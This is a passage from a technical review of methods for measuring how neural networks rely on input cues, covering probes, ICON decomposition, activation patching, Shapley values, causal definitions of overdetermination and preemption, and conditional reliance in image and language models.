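which is also zero if the activations have no component along v. The encoder can therefore reduce this penalty by removing the background from z. Fel and colleagues tracked the average activations of the four groups during training. Under Gradient, they stayed apart. Under Gradient × Input, with v regularly recomputed, the averages for land and water merged within each type of bird.

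Applying the penalties at a middle layer instead gave worst-group accuracy between 85.9% and 93.8%, and the original direction detected the background with an AUROC of at least 0.98 under every penalty. So even a penalty that can be satisfied by erasing a cue doesn't always erase the cue at the layer where the penalty is applied.

High worst-group accuracy on 256 test birds is good evidence that the background rarely changes the predicted label, though the logits may still shift a little. A probe for the background would have scored nearly the same on networks with very different worst-group accuracies.

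### Auditing for a shortcut that the network never learned

Probes have a further problem in audits, where a researcher tests a finished network for reliance on a list of suspicious cues. If a set of skin photographs shows a microscope lens in every picture of a melanoma and in no others, a probe that finds melanoma in the activations will predict the lens perfectly, even if the activations contain no trace of the lens itself. The probe's score then depends on the audit photographs as well as the network.

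*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) introduces an alternative, ICON, which estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each cue explains, given the other cues and the label. ICON finds weighted combinations of cues that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it goes through the cues one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight, and assigns each cue only the variation that the earlier ones left unexplained. Suppose melanoma alone explains 60% of the variation, the lens alone explains 40%, and both together explain 61%. If melanoma has the larger weight, ICON assigns 60% to melanoma and 1% to the lens. A probe or a separate regression for each cue would give the lens a high score.

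To test this, Rane and colleagues trained ten copies of VGG-16, an older image network, on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. They inserted an artificial lens into a share of the melanoma photographs, ranging from 0% to 90% across the networks. They checked reliance separately by comparing each network's accuracy on test images with the lens and on clean ones. The gap grew from 0.2 percentage points at a share of 10% to 7.0 points at 90%. They scaled each method's scores to sum to 100% over nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes. At the logits, ICON's score for the lens rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks.

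The comparison with probes is clearest for the network that had never seen the lens in training. Rane and colleagues audited it on nine sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation to 12%, although the network was the same throughout. The probe's score for a timestamp that no network had seen in training also rose as the timestamp became more closely correlated with the lens in the audit images, while ICON's again stayed below 1%.

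The scores also differed between layers. ICON found the lens in the early layers of both the clean network and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, as expected for something visible in the picture. From the fifth-to-last layer onwards, the lens had almost disappeared from the clean network but still accounted for a large share in the network trained with it.

Rane and colleagues treat the true importance of the lens in the clean network as zero because the network could not have learned it as a shortcut. That is reasonable for an audit of shortcuts, but it isn't quite the same as no reliance, since an unfamiliar object in a photograph may still change the logits. ICON also works only from observed correlations and assumes that the layer encodes cues linearly. Because giving credit to one correlated cue leaves less for the others, a cue that the network uses can get a low score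 if a stronger cue overlaps with it. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, and they recommend following up ICON's findings with targeted tests.

They ran such tests on networks that read brain scans. One predicted a person's age, with an average error of 2.9 years. The linear probe ranked age first, employment status second and sex third, while ICON scored both employment status and sex at practically zero. When the researchers chose test participants so that sex no longer correlated with age, the average error changed by 0.002 years. They couldn't run this test for employment status because the youngest group contained no retired people. However, a statistical test that accounted for age and the other cues found no significant link between employment status and the prediction. In a second network, which detected binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, ICON identified sex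 as the main cue. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated lowered accuracy to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Where in the network a cue is used

Probes can still detect a cue in layers where it no longer has any effect, so probing doesn't show where the network uses the cue. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) traced visual shortcut patterns through most of a network's layers and found that the same patterns were separable in a model trained without the shortcut. To find where the patterns have an effect, researchers have to change the activations.

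Activation patching runs a network on two inputs and copies some of the activations from one run into the other. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. The network computes its answer from an additional token, the CLS token, which collects information from the others.

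Huang and Chang took an image with two objects and a copy with one of them removed, then transferred the shared object's token between the two images. In the middle layers, this changed the network's count from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 2, although the object was the same. Linear probes could read the count only weakly from these tokens. In the final layers, probes read it with over 90% accuracy, but transferring the tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but replacing that token affected the answer only near the end of the network. Huang and Chang suggest that the network is still writing information into the CLS token in the middle layers, so later layers overwrite the replacement. They call this account preliminary.

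Wang and Lu turned patching into a layer-by-layer measure for ordinary cues such as the background. They pair an image x with a counterpart x′ in which the cue is missing. At layer l, they replace only the activations at the cue's original location with those from x′, and let the rest of the network finish its computation. Let z_c be the logit of the category predicted for x, and z_c(l) its value after the replacement. Withdrawability is then

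W_l = [z_c(x) − z_c(l)] / [z_c(x) − z_c(x′)].

The denominator is the effect of removing the cue from the image, and the numerator is how much of that effect the replacement reproduces. If the logit is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, a replacement that lowers it to 5.3 has a withdrawability (W) of 0.9, and one that lowers it only to 7.7 has a W of 0.1. At the input, the replacement turns x into x′, so W is 1 by construction.

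They also measure locality, the fraction of the difference between the two runs' activations that remains at the cue's original location. When withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers, they call this "lock-in". They test two networks on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a similar benchmark in which the shortcuts are the background and an accompanying object.

| Data and network | Locality falls before withdrawability | Stable lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
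|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

A depth of 0.61 means 61% of the way through the network. In most images, then, the trace of the cue spreads beyond its original location before replacing that location stops working. When Wang and Lu used replacements to correct the networks, the best layer for a correction came before lock-in in 83% to 91% of images. The best correction before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best one after it.

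In the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" means that someone deletes the cue's traces from one location halfway through the computation. The cue still influences the networks after this deletion. They do not keep using a cue that is missing from the image itself, since the logit in the denominator falls in that case.

A network can still use a cue when withdrawability (W) at a late layer is near zero. Wang and Lu kept only images whose logit clearly depends on the cue, so the network uses it in every image they tested. The layer also still carries the cue's effect, because replacing all its activations with those from x′ would make the remaining layers compute exactly the output for x′, and W would be 1. A null result at the cue's original location means that activations elsewhere are enough to maintain the effect, either because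 the information has moved or because other components act as backups. Wang and Lu conclude only that the original location is no longer sufficient to withdraw the cue's influence.

Some of this follows from the transformer's design. A standard ViT-B/16 computes its logits from the CLS token alone, and Wang and Lu never replace that token, so replacing image tokens after the last layer cannot change the logits. A null result there is therefore uninformative, although the design doesn't explain why lock-in typically begins at around 60% of the network's depth. ResNet-50 averages over all locations before it computes its logits, so a null result near its end is more informative. If replacing the background's locations there barely changes the logit, the locations that line up with the bird must carry enough information about the background to preserve its effect.

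## Redundant cues: why removing one cue at a time can miss what a model uses

Replacing the activations at one location can leave a logit almost unchanged because other locations preserve the effect. Cues in the input can be redundant in the same way. Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" if it finds either the shape of a waterbird or a watery background. For a photograph of a gull at sea, deleting the water doesn't change the answer, and neither does disguising the gull's shape. A researcher who tries only one change at a time will conclude that the classifier uses neither cue, although its answer depends only on these two cues.

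### Necessity and sufficiency

Let v(S) be the model's output when the cues in the set S keep their values and all other cues are set to 0, meaning "removed". There are many ways to remove a cue from a real image, and the choice affects the result. A cue is necessary for the output at an input if removing it alone changes the output. It is sufficient if removing every other cue leaves the output unchanged. This condition is weaker than the one used to define minimal sufficient sets, but for AND and OR the two agree when both cues are present, because adding a cue never lowers the output of either rule.

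At the input A = B = 1, the OR and AND rules both output 1. Under OR, v(A) = v(B) = 1, so each cue is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing either cue alone doesn't change the output, so both look unused. Under AND, v(A) = v(B) = 0, so each cue is necessary and neither is sufficient, and removing either one changes the output to 0.

The results reverse if the researcher starts from A = B = 0 and adds one cue instead of removing one. Setting either cue to 1 flips the output under OR but changes nothing under AND, so the AND rule's cues look unused. Two studies of the same classifier can therefore disagree if one only deletes cues from photographs of waterbirds on water and the other only pastes cues into photographs of landbirds on land.

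A model can rely on cues that are missed both by removing one cue and by showing one cue alone. For example, a model might output 1 when at least two of the cues A, B and D are present, and 0 otherwise. When all three are present, removing one leaves two, so the output stays at 1. Showing one cue alone gives 0. No single cue is necessary or sufficient, yet the three together determine every output. Detecting this dependence requires removing two cues at once, which changes the output to 0.

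### Shapley values and the interaction term

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was designed for dividing a payoff among players, and researchers now use it to divide a model's output among cues. It averages what a cue contributes over all the orders in which someone could add the cues. With two cues there are two orders. A contributes v(A) − v(none) if it comes first and v(AB) − v(B) if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

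φ_A = ½ · [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(AB) − v(B)].

At A = B = 1 with a baseline of 0, this gives A a value of ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½ under AND, and ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½ under OR. B also gets ½ under both rules.

The interaction term, which also served to detect gating, is

I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

It equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 under AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under OR.

The first bracket in the Shapley formula is the effect of showing A alone, and the second is the effect of removing A from the full input. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, and the interaction is the second minus the first.

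| Rule for the score | Effect of removing A | Effect of showing A alone | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| (A + B) / 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Shapley values always add up to v(AB) − v(none), so redundant cues still share the credit. But a developer can't tell from a value of ½ what would happen if the background disappeared, because the model's answer would flip under AND and stay the same under OR. The interaction separates these two rules, but it is zero for "A alone", for the average of A and B, and for a model that ignores both cues, so it can't show which cue matters.

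With three cues, even the sign of the interaction doesn't reliably distinguish redundant cues from cues that are required together. The three-way interaction, which extends the same alternating sum to all eight subsets of the cues, is +1 both for the rule that requires all three cues and for the rule that accepts any of them. The interaction between two cues can also depend on the third. Under "A or B or D", A and B have an interaction of −1 when D is absent and 0 when D is present, because D alone satisfies the rule. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) proposes a finer breakdown of causal effects and applies it to logic gates and language models, among other systems. Its main practical limit is that the number of ways causes can be redundant or work together grows superexponentially with the number of variables.

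### But-for causes, overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers and lawyers faced this problem long before classifiers existed. Under the but-for test, one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Removing a cue to see whether the output changes is a but-for test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) shows how the test fails with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's, and her throw does not count as a cause under the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

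This is a case of preemption, in which one cause acts and stops another from acting. If both rocks had hit the bottle at the same moment, it would have been overdetermination, in which several causes act and each would have been enough on its own. A classifier that computes the larger of a shape signal and a background signal has an overdetermined answer when both signals are at full strength. The fallback rule "use the tongue if it is visible, otherwise the ears" is closer to preemption, since a visible tongue stops the ears from affecting the logit.

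In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) fix the but-for test by letting the tester hold other variables at chosen values. If Billy doesn't throw his rock, whether the bottle breaks depends on whether Suzy throws hers. Similarly, for an OR classifier at A = B = 1, the tester can hold B at 0. Changing A from 1 to 0 then flips the output, so A counts as a cause.

With this repair, too many things can qualify as causes. If the tester may suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, then Billy's throw also makes the difference, although his rock never touched the bottle. Halpern and Pearl raise this problem themselves, using the example of two fires approaching a house. They respond by allowing only suppositions that don't interfere with the process that actually produced the effect, and by adding variables for the intermediate steps, such as whether each rock hits.

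The worry is more pressing for classifiers, because even one that normally relies on a bird's shape may depend on the background in fog. If a tester is allowed to imagine any amount of fog, the background counts as a cause of the classifier's answer even for a gull in bright sunshine.

Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter because it lets the tester hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the tester holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's throw. When both rocks hit together, neither throw is a cause by itself under this definition, but the pair is, because the bottle survives only if both throws are missing. Halpern calls each throw "part of a cause". For an OR classifier with both cues present, this amounts to removing both cues together.

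Definitions of causation still give different answers even in simple cases. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Jane is a cause of his death under the two earlier definitions by Halpern and Pearl. She is not a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, or under the NESS test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a lethal dose, Jane becomes part of a cause under the 2015 definition. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options.

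Removal tests on images have the same oddity. Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" when the strengths of shape and background add up to at least 1, and a photograph has a shape strength of 0.5 and a background strength of 1. If the tester can delete the background, doing so changes the answer, and the shape is not part of the cause. If the tester can only blur the background to 0.5, the answer changes only if the shape is also removed, so the shape is part of the cause.

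In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts twelve formal definitions in this line of work. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. Auditing a classifier rarely requires settling this, because a researcher can run the network on every combination of a few cues, and the resulting values of v(S) are the same under all twelve definitions. These values cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption when both produce an OR, so the researcher then has to look at the steps inside the network.

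### Mueller's argument and what followed

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on the internals of neural networks has the same weakness as the but-for test. Researchers usually decide whether a neuron or another component matters by changing its activation and watching the output. If either of two active neurons alone can push a third close to its maximum, changing just one of them barely affects the third, so testing neurons one at a time will miss both. Mueller expects such misses to be common because networks contain a lot of redundancy. For instance, engineers can delete many of a network's connections without much loss of performance.

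His two documented cases are both examples of preemption. The first involves attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In 2023, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Anna and Paul went out, and Paul gave the keys to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. They found "name mover" heads that promote this name, and backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the name movers. The backup heads are hard to find while the name movers are working. The second case is the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues described the same year. Later layers compensate for a layer that a researcher has disabled.

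Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components for the sake of a manageable search, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the misses systematic. He also responds to the argument that even a redundant component should have some measurable effect because networks are continuous. The effect may be tiny, he says, and researchers usually apply a cut-off that turns their measurements back into "matters" and "doesn't matter".

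He also admits that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He writes that when several components push towards the same output, their effects generally add up. This affects how serious the problem is, because if two cues each add to a logit, removing one lowers the logit even when the label stays the same. If the score is instead the larger of two equal signals, removing one cue doesn't change the logit. Measuring the logit therefore fails to reveal the cue only in the second case.

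*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical defence of intervention studies, accepts that overdetermination is everywhere in neural networks. It argues that overlapping causes are a difficulty for every theory that defines causes through interventions, and concludes that they are not a problem in principle. Mueller would probably agree, since he keeps the counterfactual theory and asks for better tests. However, the defence doesn't help determine whether a particular study missed something.

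Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, offer a more practical answer. They describe the connections inside a network as AND gates, OR gates and adders, which sum their inputs. A search that starts from a normal run of the network and corrupts connections recovers AND gates and adders completely but misses parts of OR gates. A search that starts from a corrupted run and restores connections recovers OR gates and adders completely but misses parts of AND gates. Running both makes it possible to sort the connections. Those that only the corrupting search finds belong to AND gates, those that only the restoring search finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to adders. If the two searches aren't equally sensitive, some adders end up in the wrong category.

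*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, including Mueller, 2026) measured how far the two approaches disagree in GPT-2 small. The study paired 1,000 "who gets the keys" prompts with versions in which no name repeats. It then patched each head's activation from the altered prompt into the normal run (corruption) and from the normal prompt into the altered run (restoration). The outcome was the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. For one name mover head, restoration raised this difference by 2.58, while corruption lowered it by only 0.29, so the interaction between this head and the rest of the network is about −2.3. The head ranked first of 144 by restoration and twelfth by corruption.

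Nine other heads, which help to detect the repeated name, showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by corruption, but only one did by restoration, because these heads have nothing to detect when no name repeats. A researcher who used either test alone would have missed an important part of the mechanism.

The same measurements complicate Mueller's example. Four of the backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions with the rest of the network, as redundancy would predict, but disabling the name movers hardly changed the effect of three of them. A different backup head fits the example better, since the effect of corrupting it grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled. So a negative interaction with the rest of the network isn't enough to identify which component is the substitute.

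In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every combination of the selected neurons instead of choosing some. Three small language models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the right answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often made the model favour "Simba". Tests of all 4,096 subsets showed that changing the answer rarely required the full group. Among the questions where replacing all 12 activations changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

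Overwriting either subset makes the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar", so the subsets act like an OR for producing "Simba" and more like an AND for keeping "Scar". Yavuz therefore did not find the failure that worries Mueller, in which changing one component has no effect. The effects of single neurons were also nearly additive, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the chosen threshold. Alternative subsets were most common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, as one would expect if many nearly additive changes can change its answer. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and large preferences after seeing some of the results.

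These experiments disable components rather than cues, so none of them directly measures redundancy between cues. Two heads may both carry information about the background, so that disabling one changes nothing. But deleting the background from the photograph affects both heads and can still flip the answer. Conversely, a network may combine two redundant cues in a single component that it cannot work without.

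### Removing cues jointly and showing one alone

The most direct test for redundancy is to remove A alone, B alone, and both together, then compare the three effects. Under OR at A = B = 1, removing either cue alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 1. Under AND, all three effects are 1, so removing both cues can't by itself distinguish the two rules. The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is −I, the interaction with its sign reversed. A positive difference means that each cue compensates for the loss of the other.

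The number of combinations doubles with each added cue, so twelve cues have 4,096 subsets and twenty have more than a million. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, in which the tester repeatedly picks the change with the largest effect. On an exact OR, a greedy search that removes cues can't choose a first step, because no single removal has any effect. A search that starts with no cues and adds them avoids this problem, but it gets stuck on an AND, where no single addition has any effect.

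Removing more of a model doesn't always harm its performance more. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that disabling the 26 heads in the known mechanism lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, while disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the mechanism is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is missing. Removing several parts together can therefore have a small effect even when their individual effects are large, because those effects cancel out.

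Showing a model one cue alone tests whether that cue is sufficient for its prediction, which removing one cue at a time cannot do. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built image sets that allow this test. They pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tends to go with the item, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images.

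After training, they tested the networks on two kinds of stripped-down image. A foreground-only image shows the item on a uniform background with the average colour of the dataset. A shortcut-only image shows just the coloured square, the background without the item, or the colour cast. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on either. Their summary score is

Φ = accuracy on foreground-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images.

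When the shortcut was a coloured square, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 did better on shortcut-only images at every level of correlation, even when the square had matched the item only half the time. When the shortcut was a background or a colour cast, the model mostly relied more on the item if the two had matched 50% of the time, and more on the shortcut if they had matched 95% of the time.

Like the difference score of Hermann and colleagues, Φ can be zero both for a network that can use either cue alone, with perhaps 90% accuracy on each kind of image, and for one that needs both cues, with perhaps 15%. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore interpret Φ together with the two accuracies, which distinguish these cases. Two low accuracies are still ambiguous. The network may need both cues, or it may perform poorly because the images look so unlike its training data.

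Isolating a cue is also hard. A colour cast tints the item along with everything else, so cutting out the item doesn't cleanly separate it from the cast. When the item is removed to leave only the background, filler that follows the item's outline leaves a silhouette. To avoid this, Dembinsky and colleagues cover the item with a circle in one of their training methods.

Another of their methods adds foreground-only images to the training data. It produced the clearest shift towards the item of any individual method they compared. Some of the improvement on foreground-only test images may come from training on many images of the same kind. However, accuracy also rose on complete images with randomly assigned shortcuts, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and familiarity with plain backgrounds is less likely to explain that increase.

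## Conditional reliance: how averages hide it and how it has been shown

The tests for redundant cues compare outputs at a single input. Most measures of reliance average over many inputs, which can completely hide conditional reliance. A model that uses one cue for half of its inputs and another cue for the rest can have the same averages as a model that weighs both cues for every input.

### A switch and a majority vote

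Suppose two models each receive three independent cues, A, B and C, which are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first model, a switch, outputs A if C = 1 and B otherwise. The second, a vote, outputs the majority value of the three cues.

In the switch, A is pivotal when C = 1, B is pivotal when C = 0, and C is pivotal when A and B differ. In the vote, each cue is pivotal when the other two differ. Each of these conditions holds for half of the inputs. Redrawing any one cue at random changes its value half of the time, so in both models the output changes in ½ · ½ = ¼ of cases. A researcher therefore can't tell the models apart by average importance.

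They look different once the researcher separates the inputs by the value of C. The table gives the share of inputs at which A and B are pivotal.

| Inputs | A in the switch | B in the switch | A in the vote | B in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| C = 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| C = 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The choice of which cue to split by matters. When A is 1, both models follow the rule "B OR C". When A is 0, the switch follows "B AND NOT C" and the vote follows "B AND C", but under either rule each remaining cue is pivotal half of the time. Splitting by A therefore gives identical numbers for the two models, and so does splitting by B.

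Averages that keep the sign of an effect can hide reliance on a cue when its positive and negative effects cancel. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the average output from ¼ to ¾ in both models. Changing C does the same in the vote. In the switch, C raises the output when A = 1 and B = 0 and lowers it when A = 0 and B = 1, so the average stays at ½. A plot of the switch's average output against C would be flat, even though C is pivotal for half of the inputs. *Effector* (2024) describes a software package for plots of this kind. The package scores how much each average curve hides. It also splits the inputs into regions where the cues interact only weakly and draws one curve per region.

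### Testing for interactions and measuring within regions

The general method is to measure reliance separately within each context. If the cue that defines the context is unknown, testing pairs of cues for interactions can help find it. In the switch, the interaction is +1 between A and C, −1 between B and C, and 0 between A and B, whatever the value of the third cue. This pattern identifies C as the selector. Twenty cues form only 190 pairs, far fewer than the number of subsets.

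Interactions can cancel out when averaged, too. In the vote, any two cues have an interaction of +1 when the third cue is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The average is zero, as it would be for a weighted sum, even though every pair of cues in the vote interacts. Averaging the squares of the interactions avoids this problem.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) offers GADGET, a method for finding regions, and PINT, a test for interactions. It criticises an earlier procedure because it reports spurious interactions as true ones when a model has learned them. This is a fault if the aim is to learn about the world from the model, but not if the aim is to study reliance, because a model that has learned a spurious interaction depends on it.

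Splitting the test images by context also makes the groups smaller. If a context occurs in 30 of 1,000 test images and a cue is pivotal in half of those 30, the margin of error on that proportion is about 18 percentage points. With many possible contexts, some will appear to change a cue's influence by chance, so a researcher should confirm any difference on new images.

Explaining one prediction at a time might seem to avoid averaging altogether, but popular methods for doing so still average behind the scenes. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show this for Shapley values with a numerical switch:

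f = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ otherwise.

For an input with x₆ ≤ 0, changing x₃ alone has no effect. Yet x₃ generally gets a nonzero Shapley value, proportional to a₃ times the distance of x₃ from its mean. This happens because the calculation uses random values for the cues it has not yet added. Until it adds x₆, some of the random values for x₆ are positive and select the formula that uses x₃.

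The same thing happens in the switch with three binary cues. At A = B = C = 1, with random values for the cues not yet added, the Shapley values are 3/8 for A, 1/8 for B and 0 for C. Amoukou and Brunel regard giving credit to a cue like B as a defect. Shapley values make a legitimate comparison between this input and an average one, in which C might have been 0 and B would have mattered. But a developer would be wrong to take the 1/8 to mean that the model used B at this input.

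Their alternative, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same cues are important and reports each cue's importance within the group. It measures importance by comparing the best predictor with access to the cue to the best one without it. This handles switches better, but it inherits the problem with redundant cues, since a predictor fitted without one of them can use the other.

### Conditional rules imposed on an image classifier

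Fel and colleagues trained readouts on the activations of a frozen DINOv3 Large network to follow a rule for English springers, "the tongue when it is visible, otherwise the ears". This is a test case in which researchers know in advance when each cue is meant to be used.

To describe the rule, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Theirs had 300 directions, about 16 of them active at a time, and some corresponded to recognisable parts of the image such as a tongue or an ear. Nobody had to label the images for these parts. The penalty added to the training error was

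ω = E[ Σₖ 1(zₖ > 0) · ν(z, vₖ)² ].

Here zₖ is the activity of the direction that stands for context k, and the indicator 1(zₖ > 0) is 1 if that direction is active and 0 if it is not. The direction vₖ stands for the attribute that the readout should ignore in this context, and ν measures how strongly the logit depends on it. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the expectation, which would reward the unwanted dependence. Its general formula for the penalty has no minus sign.)

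For the springer rule, the tongue can serve as the context and the ears as the attribute to ignore. Suppose the tongue direction is active in 40% of images and ν for the ears is 2 in every image. The penalty is then 0.4 · 2² = 1.6. It falls to zero if the readout stops responding to the ears in those 40% of images, however much it uses them in the other 60%. A linear readout couldn't ignore the ears in only some images, because it responds equally strongly to movement along a direction in every image. Fel and colleagues used readouts with several layers.

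The context in this formula is the activity of a direction, which may not match what a person would see. If a red collar also activated the tongue direction, the penalty would apply to dogs with red collars and closed mouths. The researchers tested the trained readouts by masking regions of the photographs, which is important because masking doesn't depend on the directions used in training.

They ran this test on two rules for golf balls. Under the first, the classifier relies on the tee if there is one and otherwise on the ball. The second rule is the same, but with a watermark in place of the tee. In each photograph, they masked either the region that the rule selects or the other region, and measured the percentage drop in the golf-ball logit. Because any mask damages an image, and a larger mask usually damages it more, they also placed control masks of equal area elsewhere in the same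 photograph. A drop counts as evidence for reliance on the tee only if it exceeds the drop from the control.

The results for photographs that contain a tee or a watermark were:

| Readout | Drop from masking the tee or watermark | Drop from masking the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tee rule | about 27% | about 7% |
| Trained on the watermark rule | about 33% | about 6% |
| Trained to rely on the ball | none | about 50% |

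In photographs without a tee or watermark, the conditional readouts behaved like the readout trained to rely on the ball. An average over both kinds of photograph would have shown moderate reliance on both regions, much as an ordinary weighted sum would.

The drops of 27% and 33% may understate how much the readouts used the tee and the watermark. Masking a tee removes both a cue and the context in which the readout is supposed to ignore the ball. If the ball were a perfect fallback, the readout would then use it instead, and the ball might support the logit just as well. This is the preemption problem from the study of causation, and masking the tee and the ball together would help resolve it.

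In four other classes, Fel and colleagues trained pairs of readouts to depend on different parts of the same images. One chainsaw readout lost about 75% of its logit when they masked the wood and almost nothing when they masked the saw. The other lost about 63% when they masked the saw and gained slightly when they masked the wood. For parachutes, the original readout, which didn't have this training, lost only about 7% when they masked either the canopy or the person, while the trained readouts lost 29% and 60% when they masked the region each was trained to depend on. The original readout's small drops could mean that each region compensates for the other or that the readout also uses the rest of the image.

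Fel and colleagues chose the rules and trained the readouts to follow them, so these experiments show that conditional reliance is possible and that masking within contexts can detect it, but not how often it arises in ordinary training.

### Should a single word predict the label?

In language, the right answer often requires conditional reliance. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Changing "bad" to "good" makes the label positive after "very" and negative after "not".

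Negation thus reverses the effect of another word rather than turning it on or off like a switch. Swapping "good" and "bad" changes the output in all four phrases, so the choice between them has an influence of 1 with or without "not". A researcher who splits the phrases by "not" will therefore see no difference unless they also record the direction of the effect.

No single word predicts the label in this set, since each appears once with a positive label and once with a negative one. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that data for language understanding should always have this property. For a task with two labels, they require

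P(y = 1 | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every single feature xᵢ,

and they call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones. But it can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by this word alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore call all correlations between simple features and labels spurious.

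They also explain why real datasets fail the condition. Suppose that people who write or select examples reject a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the remaining examples with this word, the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this bias, but it does make the bias easier to detect.

Gardner and colleagues tested for such correlations in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With three balanced labels, each word should appear with each label a third of the time. Because they were testing 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times fails if it appears with one label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times fails at about 36%. Many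 words failed, including "cat", "sleeping" and "nobody", all associated with contradiction.

To test whether models learn these correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it and the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a higher probability for the most associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 7.9 for "neither" and 12.5 for "contradicts". Because the test presents each word alone, it can't show how the model uses that word in a full sentence, as they acknowledge. A model that handles negation perfectly could still favour "contradicts" when its only input is "nobody".

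Editing examples and relabelling them can weaken the correlations between single words and labels, but only if the edits change the label at the right rate. If each edit changes few words, about half of the edits should change the label. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits came close to this balance, and almost all single-word correlations disappeared. On film reviews, nearly every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had correlations on about the same scale as the originals, as one would expect if the edits mostly reversed the labels and left most words in place.

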